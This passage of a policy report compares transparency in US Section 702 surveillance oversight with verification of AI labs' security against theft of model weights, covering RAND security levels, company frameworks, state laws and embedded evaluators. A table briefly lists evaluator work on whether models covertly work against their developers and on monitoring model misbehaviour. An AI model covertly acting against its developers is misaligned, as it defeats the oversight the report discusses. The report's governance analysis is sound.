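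President Biden addressed both of the court's objections in an executive order of October 2022. It limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and set up a new way to complain. A European complains to a national data protection authority, which passes the complaint to an ODNI official to investigate. The complainant can then ask for a review by the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the executive branch whose judges can read classified files and issue binding decisions. At the end, the complainant is told that the reviewers either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy, but not which of the two happened or whether there was any surveillance.

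The complainant cannot check such an answer, so the Board has a part in the system. The Attorney General consults it when choosing the judges, and the order calls for it to review the agencies' new privacy rules and, every year, the complaint process. The Commission relied on these safeguards when it approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the replacement for Privacy Shield, in July 2023.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision, arguing among other things that the new review court was not independent. The General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025. It noted that the Attorney General could dismiss the review court's judges only for cause, and it counted the Board's oversight among the safeguards. The Board had lost its quorum by then, but the General Court assessed the decision on the facts of July 2023. It added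 that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend the arrangement if protections weaken.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. Such appeals are limited to points of law, so the Board's later troubles are unlikely to decide this one. They could matter more if a national court sent the Court of Justice a new case. In its 2015 ruling on Schrems's complaint, the Court said that judges reviewing a decision of this kind must also consider what has happened since it was adopted.

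### Better evidence for the opposition

Before 2013, civil liberties groups had to argue from suspicion, and officials could dismiss their claims as uninformed speculation. The disclosures let the groups quote judges and the FBI's own figures. In a letter on November 12, 2026, 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Hannah James of the Brennan Center, which signed the letter, said that the government had long abused the law "to spy on Americans." The groups could support that claim with court opinions that the government itself had published.

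The disclosures gave critics more usable evidence than they gave supporters, because an admitted violation is easier to believe than a claimed success whose proof is secret. Even an agency that improves steadily will therefore keep giving its opponents failures to quote.

Defenders of the program point out that government overseers found most of these violations, the court made the agencies respond, and the FBI changed its systems. They see informed opposition as a sign that oversight works, and argue that Congress could write better rules in 2024 because it knew what had gone wrong. This argument is persuasive about the FBI's searches, where publication and congressional pressure accompanied changes. It is less persuasive as evidence that openness achieved the agencies' own aims, since officials had hoped it would also win support for the program.

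Each audience could check something that an ordinary reader could not:

| Audience | What it could check beyond the public record | What it still could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and judiciary committees | Classified court opinions and agency briefings | Violations that nobody had reported |
| Judges in criminal cases | Classified evidence about one defendant | How the whole program worked in practice |
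| European Commission | Answers from US officials and the Board in joint reviews | The classified files behind those answers |
| European courts | Evidence and arguments from the parties | US classified files |
| Advocacy groups | Documents they won in lawsuits, before others saw them | Anything still classified |

Lawmakers with better access to classified material still disagreed. Wyden and Cotton sat on the same intelligence committee and could read the same secret opinion, but Wyden thought it was a reason to change the law, while Cotton still wanted the law renewed.

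## What happens when the government stops cooperating?

The Board, the surveillance court's published opinions and ODNI's statistics all depend on the executive branch. The President fills the Board's seats, officials decide when the public may read an opinion, and the agencies supply the numbers. The three have fared differently since January 2025. The White House fired the Board's Democratic members, which left it unable to vote. ODNI missed the legal deadline for publishing the surveillance court's opinion of March 17, 2026, but it released its annual statistical report on schedule, two weeks after that ruling.

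### Empty seats before 2025

Presidents of both parties had let the Board go idle long before anyone fired its members. After Congress made it independent in 2007, it had no members for more than four years, first under George W. Bush and then under Obama. It lacked its quorum of three again from January 2017 to October 2018, and for most of that time its only member was Elisebeth Cook, one of the two dissenters of 2014. A shorter gap followed under Biden, from mid-2021 to early 2022.

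These gaps mostly came from slow nominations and confirmations, so a president who wants a quiet Board can wait for terms to run out. A member whose term has ended may stay for up to a year, but if the Senate hasn't confirmed a successor by then, the seat becomes empty.

### The firings of January 2025

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. Neither did, and the White House dismissed them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Trump had nominated both men in 2018. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also lost her seat, though she was due to leave within days. The fifth seat was already vacant, so Beth Williams was the only member left.

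LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. They alleged that the firings were meant only to deny the Board a quorum and "starve Congress of the information it needs to legislate." The complaint overstated the effect, since the staff still reported on Section 702 in April 2026, though without a Board vote or the chance of a dissent.

The White House's firings ended the Board's quorum about a year early. Felten's term ended on January 29, 2025, but he could have stayed until January 29, 2026. Until then, he, LeBlanc and Williams would have made a quorum. After that, the Board would have lost its quorum even without the firings, unless a new member took office.

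### A statute that says nothing about firing

The Board's founding statute does not say whether the President may dismiss its members. The fired members could point out that the 2004 act creating the first Board said members served at the President's pleasure, and that Congress dropped that line in 2007, when it moved the Board out of the White House and gave members fixed six-year terms. The Board's job also seemed to require some protection from dismissal, because members cannot freely criticize a president's counterterrorism programs if he can fire them for it.

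Judge Reggie Walton of the federal district court in Washington ruled for LeBlanc and Felten on May 21, 2025. He held that Congress had created the Board as an independent body and had implicitly protected its members from dismissal. He declared their firings void and ordered the Board to treat both men as members.

The government appealed, arguing that the statute's silence favors the President. On July 1 three appeals judges suspended Walton's order because they thought the government would probably win. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) sets out the reasoning in steps:

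- The Board's members report to nobody except the President, so they are "principal officers" of the United States.
- The President can normally dismiss such officers at will.
- If Congress wants to restrict that power, it must say so in very clear language, and this statute contains none.
- Courts have occasionally read a restriction into a silent statute, but only for bodies that decide cases, such as the commission that once ruled on war claims. The Board decides no cases. It analyzes what the executive branch does and gives advice.

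The order does not mention the line that Congress deleted in 2007. The deletion is good evidence that Congress wanted to change something about the members' position. But Congress did not write that members may be fired only for cause, though it had done so for officials at other agencies. The government had the stronger case under the rule the appeals judges applied, which requires explicit words.

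LeBlanc and Felten also argued that the firings harmed the public, because a Board without a quorum could not carry out its legal duties. The judges answered that members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board had made similar arguments to the Supreme Court, but it let the government keep them out while their cases continued. The Supreme Court had reasoned that letting a dismissed officer keep exercising executive power risks more harm to the government than a wrongful dismissal does to the officer. The judges therefore gave little weight to the oversight body's inability to work, although this was the harm that mattered most to people outside the lawsuit.

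The full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension on July 18. In August twenty states and Arizona's legislature filed a brief supporting the government. The judges then put the case on hold to wait for a Supreme Court decision about another agency.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Her case was stronger than LeBlanc's in one respect, because a statute expressly allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that restriction in 1935.

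On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* describes the ruling as giving presidents "unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies." The next day the justices declined to hear an appeal by a fired member of the Merit Systems Protection Board.

The decision badly weakens the fired Board members' case. They had argued about what Congress meant in 2007, which hardly matters if Congress could not have protected them even explicitly. Their best remaining argument is probably that the Board exercises too little executive power for a president to need control over it. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies and take them to court, while the Board can only read, report and recommend. The government can reply that the Board still belongs to the executive branch, and that the appeals judges have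 already treated its advisory role as a reason to give its members less protection.

The appeals court had not decided the case by mid-November 2026. On November 13, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging it to side with the fired members. Four days later, a panel of the same court considered how *Slaughter* affects the removal of members from two small government boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). The panel's ruling could limit or confirm the President's power over other small agencies.

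Even a victory for LeBlanc and Felten would no longer restore the quorum. According to Walton's order, Felten could serve until January 29, 2026 at the latest, and that date passed while the case was on hold. LeBlanc's term runs until January 29, 2028, but he and Williams would make only two members.

### A board of one

With one member, the Board cannot hold a valid vote, so it cannot adopt findings or recommendations in its own name. The staff published the April 2026 report under a policy for periods without a quorum, which the Board had adopted three months before the firings. Without that policy, the report might not have come out. But earlier Boards approved only a limited number of projects for the staff to finish, and the members who could have approved more are gone.

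Williams's term ended on January 29, 2026. Under the same rule that applied to Felten, she may stay until the Senate confirms a successor or until January 29, 2027, whichever comes first. Unless somebody new takes office by then, the Board will have no members, as was the case between 2008 and 2012.

### The opinion of March 17, 2026

On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year but also found serious problems with it. The public knows of these problems only through press reports and the guarded remarks of senators who have read the court's opinion. The problems concern filtering tools like the one the FBI switched off in early 2025.

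According to the Brennan Center's summary of the press reports, the FBI then used a similar tool without following the rules for queries, "this time, seemingly with DOJ's blessing."

If the Justice Department did approve the second tool, the case is more serious than the first, because only the judge would have objected. In 2024 the department's own overseers had found the problem and taken it to the court. The 2026 ruling would then depend on what "query" means in the statute, and Congress has required the government to publish that kind of legal interpretation since 2015. But these accounts of a secret document are secondhand and do not show how many Americans' messages the analysts read.

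| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 17 | The surveillance court issues the opinion |
| April | The Justice Department delivers it to Congress |
| April 30 | Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead the intelligence committee, ask for its release within 15 days |
| May 15 | The 15 days run out |
| September 13 | 180 days have passed since the ruling |
| October 27 | 180 days have passed since the senators' letter |
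| November 24 | EPIC sues for the opinion |

Senator Ron Wyden agreed to let Section 702 continue for 45 days in the spring in exchange for the senators' letter. He had wanted a shorter extension, The Intercept reported. The letter, which Wyden's office published, named no consequence if officials refused, and Congress passed the extension the same day, so the government got what it wanted without first having to comply. The administration ignored the request, according to his office's *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*. On June 3 Wyden told colleagues that it had "refused to comply."

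The legal deadline came later. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, dates the breach to September 13, 180 days after the ruling. That date is disputable because the 180 days run from the start of the declassification review, not from the ruling. But Cotton and Warner wrote on April 30 that the review was already under way, so the 180 days ended by October 27 at the latest. When Laperruque accused the administration of breaking the law two days after that, the deadline had passed under either calculation.

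The opinion was 252 days old when EPIC sued. Three earlier opinions took nearly a year or longer to come out, but they predate the deadline that Congress added in 2024.

Officials do not seem to have explained the delay in public, though they may have innocent reasons for it. A detailed account of the filtering tools could show foreign governments how analysts work, and ODNI changed heads twice in 2026, from Tulsi Gabbard to Bill Pulte and then to Jay Clayton. But reviewers finished with the 2025 opinion in 178 days, even though it also discussed a filtering tool. Officials also have the option of publishing a summary in place of the opinion, and there is no sign that they have used it. The administration had an obvious motive to wait, since Congress was deciding whether to renew the program, but that alone does not prove that this is why it held the opinion back.

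Whatever the reason, the government has benefited from one part of the ruling while hiding another. Since Section 702 expired, it has continued collecting under the court's March approval, which EPIC calls the only legal document that allows the program to continue.

### Who could force its release

The surveillance court cannot easily publish the opinion on its own. Its rules let a judge ask for publication, but the executive branch removes the classified facts. When the ACLU claimed a constitutional right to read such opinions, the Justice Department argued that only the executive branch had authority to release them, as Reason's *Secret Surveillance Warrants Remain Secret* recounts. The ACLU would have accepted redactions needed to serve compelling government interests, according to its *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge to Secrecy*. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent,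 doubted the argument that courts have no say, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the question remains open.

Congress has a stronger tool that it hardly ever considers using. Under a 1976 Senate resolution, the intelligence committee can vote to disclose classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can publish it anyway. This would take a majority willing to override the president on national security, and in October senators complained by letter instead.

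EPIC requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October, got no response from ODNI, and sued in the federal district court in Washington. The act normally gives an agency twenty working days to answer. After that, anyone who made a request can sue without having to show that the secrecy harmed them. A judge can make ODNI search for the document, explain each deletion and release what it has no right to withhold. But the act exempts properly classified information, and judges seldom overrule an agency's account of what would damage national security, so the suit is more likely to produce a heavily redacted opinion than a full one. It may also take too long to inform Congress's decision on renewal.

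The duty to inform Congress worked better than the duty to inform the public. The Justice Department must send such opinions to the relevant committees within 45 days, and it delivered this one in time. Ron Wyden could therefore warn colleagues about it on April 13, in a letter that his office published. Otherwise, the administration could have kept even the existence of the criticism secret for much longer. Senators who had read the opinion still could not describe its contents in public.

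### Why the statistics came out on schedule

ODNI published its statistics for 2025 on April 1, 2026, while the government was withholding the opinion. The 2015 USA FREEDOM Act requires both kinds of publication, so a legal duty cannot explain why the government released only the statistics.

Part of the reason is that statistics take less work to release than court opinions. The agencies already keep most of the numbers for audits, the court and Congress, so ODNI mainly has to collect and check them. Before it can release an opinion, officials from several agencies have to agree on what to remove from dozens of pages about how surveillance works. Statistics also give them less to argue about, because a total seldom reveals a method.

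Habit probably helps too. The 2026 report was the thirteenth, and journalists and privacy groups look for a new one every spring, so they would notice within weeks if it failed to appear. Court opinions come out at irregular intervals, and outsiders often do not know a ruling exists until the government releases it. The March opinion is an exception, because the press and Wyden revealed its existence early.

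Most totals also embarrass the government less than a judge's account does. A yearly total of searches does not show that an analyst looked up a senator or thousands of political donors. The administration also had something to gain from publishing the FBI's total, because it was asking Congress to renew Section 702 that April and the total was still far below the 2023 figure.

But the statistics can embarrass the government. In 2022, ODNI voluntarily published a figure of up to 3.4 million FBI searches, which led to terrible headlines. The latest report shows a record number of foreign targets and a nearly tenfold rise in searches made solely for evidence of a crime. Officials will evidently accept some bad publicity to keep an established publication going.

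The government also controls what the statistics count. If the agencies left out searches made with filtering tools, ODNI could still publish on time and in full by its own definitions, but the figures would be less informative. Anyone can notice a missed deadline, but readers usually learn that a count is incomplete only from a court opinion or a leak, and in this case they cannot read the opinion.

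It is also unclear whether anyone in the administration wanted to stop the report. Its release shows that the statistics can still be published under a government that dislikes disclosure in general, but not that they would be if officials were determined to suppress a particular number.

### What makes a measure durable

| Measure | Who can stop it | Penalty for stopping it | Who outside the executive branch can enforce it |
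|---|---|---|---|
| Board reports | The President, by firing members or nominating nobody; the Senate, by confirming nobody | None | Fired members can sue, with poor prospects since *Slaughter* |
| Publication of court opinions | ODNI and the Justice Department, by delaying their review | None in the publication rule | Anyone can sue under the Freedom of Information Act, but seldom obtains classified facts |
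| Annual statistical report | ODNI, or agencies that withhold their counts | None in the reporting rule | Congress, through its budget and other powers; courts have not tested it |
| Yearly approval of Section 702 procedures, while the law was in force | The surveillance court, by refusing | The government loses its authority to collect | The surveillance court |

Three of these measures carry no automatic penalty. They lasted as long as officials thought disclosure was worth the trouble or refusing would hurt them politically. But the government needed the yearly approval, which gave officials a reason to answer the court's questions about the FBI's filter before its 2025 ruling. They had no comparable reason to meet the Senate leaders' May 15 deadline.

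A penalty only helps if it affects something the government cannot easily do without. Even the lapse of Section 702 in June put little immediate pressure on the agencies to publish, because they could keep collecting under the March approval. The European Commission's power to suspend Privacy Shield seems to have helped refill the Board in 2018. The Commission has the same power over the replacement arrangement, yet the Board's seats have stayed empty since 2025. So an outside body must also be willing to use its power, and suspending the arrangement would hurt European companies too.

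Instead of accepting a letter in April, Congress could have made the 45-day extension take effect only after ODNI released the opinion. A permanent rule would end the court's yearly approval early if officials missed the 180-day deadline. Supporters of the program would reasonably object that a slow review could then shut down useful surveillance, and people would lose protection because of a delay they didn't cause. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the court grant a short extension when officials give a good reason.

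Independence also depends on who keeps the records. The federal courts' administrative office publishes its own yearly count of surveillance orders, and the President cannot fire the judges who supervise it. That count could continue if ODNI stopped publishing. It would include the orders the surveillance court issued, but not how often FBI agents searched for Americans in the collected data, because only the FBI has those records.

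## How does AI lab security differ from a surveillance program?

The FBI can count its searches because its own employees make them. A company that says its model weights are safe is claiming that other people have failed to steal them. Some of those people may work for foreign intelligence services that try to avoid detection, so the company could believe its claim and still be wrong.

### What a thief would gain

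The public needs to judge the claim that a company can keep a capable state from copying the weights of its best models. Copying leaves the original in place, so the company won't find anything missing. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and a thief would save that expense. Running a stolen model is cheap by comparison. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the policy research organization RAND, put the cost at under half a cent for about 750 words. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards, many of which are in the weights.

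### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights or help a thief reach them, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the measures |
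|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
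| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

A lab that claims it can stop states is therefore claiming to have reached SL4 or SL5. By RAND's definitions, a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, but at SL5 a company could only "plausibly" claim to stop most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible."

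The experts disagreed about what the upper levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. Even if a company announced its level, readers would not know for certain what attacks the company could withstand. RAND also did not design the levels as a certification scheme, so nobody awards them.

Their meaning may also change over time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more dangerous. Defenses that would have stopped a criminal group in 2024 may not stop the same group today.

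The levels are still in use, and two documents from 2026 build on them. One is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for the top level, written with input from security staff at AI companies. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The goal is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

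One proposal for protecting model weights is to keep them in an isolated enclave with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte per second. Copying them would take about 23 days, even if the attacker had defeated every software defense.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar scale to the methods companies use to build their models. An employee can pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation, so a company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead.

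### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company, which makes the Claude models, plans to manage catastrophic risks. It recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level on its own. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise that if it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.

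In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing weights, but cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. "Most attackers" is a weak standard, because a company could stop every amateur and criminal and still lose its weights to a determined state. Anthropic's May 2025 policy used the phrase "non-state attackers," which was clearer because it explicitly excluded states.

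The roadmap is more informative about unfinished work. In February 2026, Anthropic planned to explore extreme security practices, including isolated networks, because the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target it. By May, it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*. In October, it reported that it had built prototypes but had not focused on the matching physical security "in favor of other work." This admission is fairly credible because a company gains little by inventing it, but readers still cannot learn from it how close a state could get to the weights.

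In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it says explains how its safety and security practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Its older *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, before any release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It also paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The pause was presumably expensive, which suggests that the concern was real, but it reveals little about how well OpenAI protects its model weights.

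Lisa Thiergart, lead author of the SL5 draft, said in the talk *Security* that the companies' actual security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere," and gave her own estimate.

### Why "no thefts detected" is weak evidence

Surveillance reports mostly describe what officials did and recorded. There were gaps, such as the FBI's filter searches, but FBI employees made those searches with an FBI tool that the Justice Department could examine. Someone stealing from an AI company, by contrast, chooses the method and tries to stay out of the company's logs.

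A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a state stole a company's weights last year, and a 30 percent chance that the company would have noticed a theft. Now imagine 100 companies in this position:

- 20 companies lost their weights. Six of them noticed and 14 did not.
- 80 companies lost nothing.
- 94 companies can therefore truthfully say that they have detected no theft, and 14 of those 94 are victims.

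Fourteen out of 94 is about 15 percent. Hearing "no thefts detected" should lower a reader's estimate only from 20 percent to 15. The result depends heavily on how good the company is at noticing:

| Chance of noticing a theft | Chance of a theft after hearing that the company detected none |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

The table was calculated on the assumption that companies reveal every theft they discover. If they kept half of those thefts secret, the 15 percent in the example would rise to about 18 percent.

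Outsiders do not know how likely a company is to detect the theft of a model, and the company may not know either. RAND gives reasons to think detection is unlikely when the thief is a state. Most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also cites leaks of models made by Meta and Mistral, which people noticed because the models appeared online. An intelligence agency would keep its copy secret, so known leaks are a poor guide to the chance of detecting theft by a state.

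A lack of known thefts is slightly better evidence of security in past years than in recent months, because older thefts have had longer to come to light. But a company that spends less on monitoring will detect fewer thefts, so a clean record may reflect poor monitoring.

In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to improper access to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic closed it the day it found out, and reported that nobody had taken any weights. The case shows that people with far fewer resources than a state can go unnoticed for weeks, but not that the weights were exposed, because copying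 weights is much harder than using a model and a company can guard them more closely.

Anthropic's internal monitoring also has gaps. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that one form of monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for threats. That should raise the chance of detection, although a skilled attacker would try to avoid or alter these records too.

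### What a company can safely describe

Section 702 surveillance kept growing after the government described it in public. Some foreigners may have changed their habits after reading about it, but the program could work even if some of them knew about it. By contrast, a single attacker who learns of a flaw in a company's defenses may be able to use it the same day. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections. RAND accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly publish.

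This argument does not justify keeping everything secret. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave works even if the thief knows about it, and the public SL5 draft describes many other defenses. A company can also describe a flaw after fixing it. The case for secrecy is strongest for unfixed flaws, but an outsider would most need to know about those to judge whether a state could get in today.

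### Private companies and their secrets

Anthropic's policy lists trade secrets as a reason to redact its risk reports, along with legal duties, public safety and privacy. The company promises to acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. But it decides for itself what to remove, and it can withhold a passage to keep it from either competitors or spies. Outsiders cannot sue for the missing passages under the Freedom of Information Act, because the Act does not cover private companies.

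No court reviews an AI company's security every year, the way the surveillance court reviewed Section 702. A judge might hear a lawsuit after a theft, but only if somebody discovered the theft. Some states now require companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and in a June proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) counted the unauthorized removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. But a company can report only the incidents it knows about.

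Companies can also rewrite their own rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and it describes its roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but a promise that a reader relied on in the spring may be worded differently by the summer.

### Too little instead of too much

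Critics of surveillance feared that the agencies were doing too much, while the fear about AI companies is that they do too little to protect their models. Strong security slows research, and RAND expected SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels. The company would bear these sacrifices immediately, but much of the harm would fall on other people if a hostile state obtained the weights. Even a company with honest and competent managers may therefore choose weaker security than the public would want.

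A falling number is harder to interpret in AI lab security than in surveillance. A drop in FBI searches for Americans was good news for privacy, at least if the count was complete, but a drop in security alerts at an AI company could mean either that fewer people are attacking it or that fewer people are looking for attacks.

Protecting weights also involves some intrusion on employees. The SL5 draft sorts them into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those with more access. At the top tier, it requires two people to be present in the most sensitive areas and restricts what employees may do after they leave. A company that took the risk of theft seriously enough to satisfy the public would have to watch its staff very closely.

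### Secret evidence and interested parties

Intelligence agencies and AI companies both hold the best evidence about themselves, and both want outsiders to believe them. Intelligence officials wanted Congress to renew their programs, while AI companies want customers and investors and would presumably like to avoid strict regulation. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks in November 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." The delay has a real cost, but the company sets the test and decides whether it has passed. The SL5 draft has a similar weakness. It borrows ODNI's construction standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but lets a company's own security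 chief or site manager certify that a building meets them.

Outsiders therefore have to rely on people with access, as they did with the Board and the surveillance court. Anthropic has promised to share each final, unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, and its policy provides for outside reviewers in some cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has publicly criticized one section of the company's February 2026 report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a staff survey cited in that section provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

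METR could reach that judgment by reading the argument and the survey results. A reviewer of weight security could check whether the promised defenses exist and try to break through them. But if a state has already copied the weights without leaving a trace, neither the reviewer nor the company will find evidence of it in the logs. The Board did not have this problem with the phone records, because the NSA knew it had collected them.

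## Which features could be used to report on AI lab security?

A reviewer inside an AI company could identify and test its defenses, but could not prove that no state had ever got past them. Several features of surveillance reporting would help the public judge such a review. The comparison with surveillance is this report's own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervision as the precedent when he called in September 2026 for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

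Some of these features already exist in state laws and in the companies' agreements with evaluators. So far, neither the laws nor the agreements seem to have led to a public test of whether a government could steal a company's models.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company that planned to stop only amateur hackers could comply by describing that plan accurately.

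A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as ZwillGen explains. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years. It may not make materially false statements about how it follows its framework. Before passing the bill, lawmakers weakened this rule by exempting statements made reasonably and in good faith and by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

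Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. From 2027 the office is to publish a yearly summary that combines the reports without naming the companies. The Assembly's bill analysis lists unauthorized copying of weights as one of these incidents, but under the law it qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and studied it quietly, no one could trace any injury to the theft, so the company would probably not have to report it even if it found out. The yearly summary could therefore show no thefts in a year when a company knew of one.

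New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline helps only when a company knows that an incident has happened.

Illinois's audit requirement is the closest equivalent to the surveillance court's yearly review of Section 702. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the law, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require independent audits of large developers every year, starting in 2028. The public could learn a lot about security from these audits if the auditors try to break through a company's defenses. If they only check that the company follows its own framework, a company with a modest framework will pass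 easily.

### The agreements with evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls their access "employee-like." It explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because competitors or malicious actors could use some of it. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them.

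Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that both companies tried to control what evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves its newer evaluators' reports.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen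 the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), do not let OpenAI request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined.

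| Arrangement | Who can redact or delay | Is theft of weights a stated subject? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic can require redactions, but not block a report | No; its first reports concern how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with more control than it has over METR | No; models, alignment and safeguards |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions and delay | No; whether models covertly work against their developers |
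| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions and delay, and bars results about internal-only models | No; the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions and delay | No; misbehavior by models, monitoring and the models' inner workings |
| Frameworks under SB 53 | The company redacts its own document | Yes, but only as a description by the company |

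METR's position at Anthropic is the best opportunity for a security review, because Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, and some of Anthropic's commitments concern security. "Employee-like" access might not be enough, because a well-protected company should not let most employees see how it guards its model weights.

### Reviewers who can see everything

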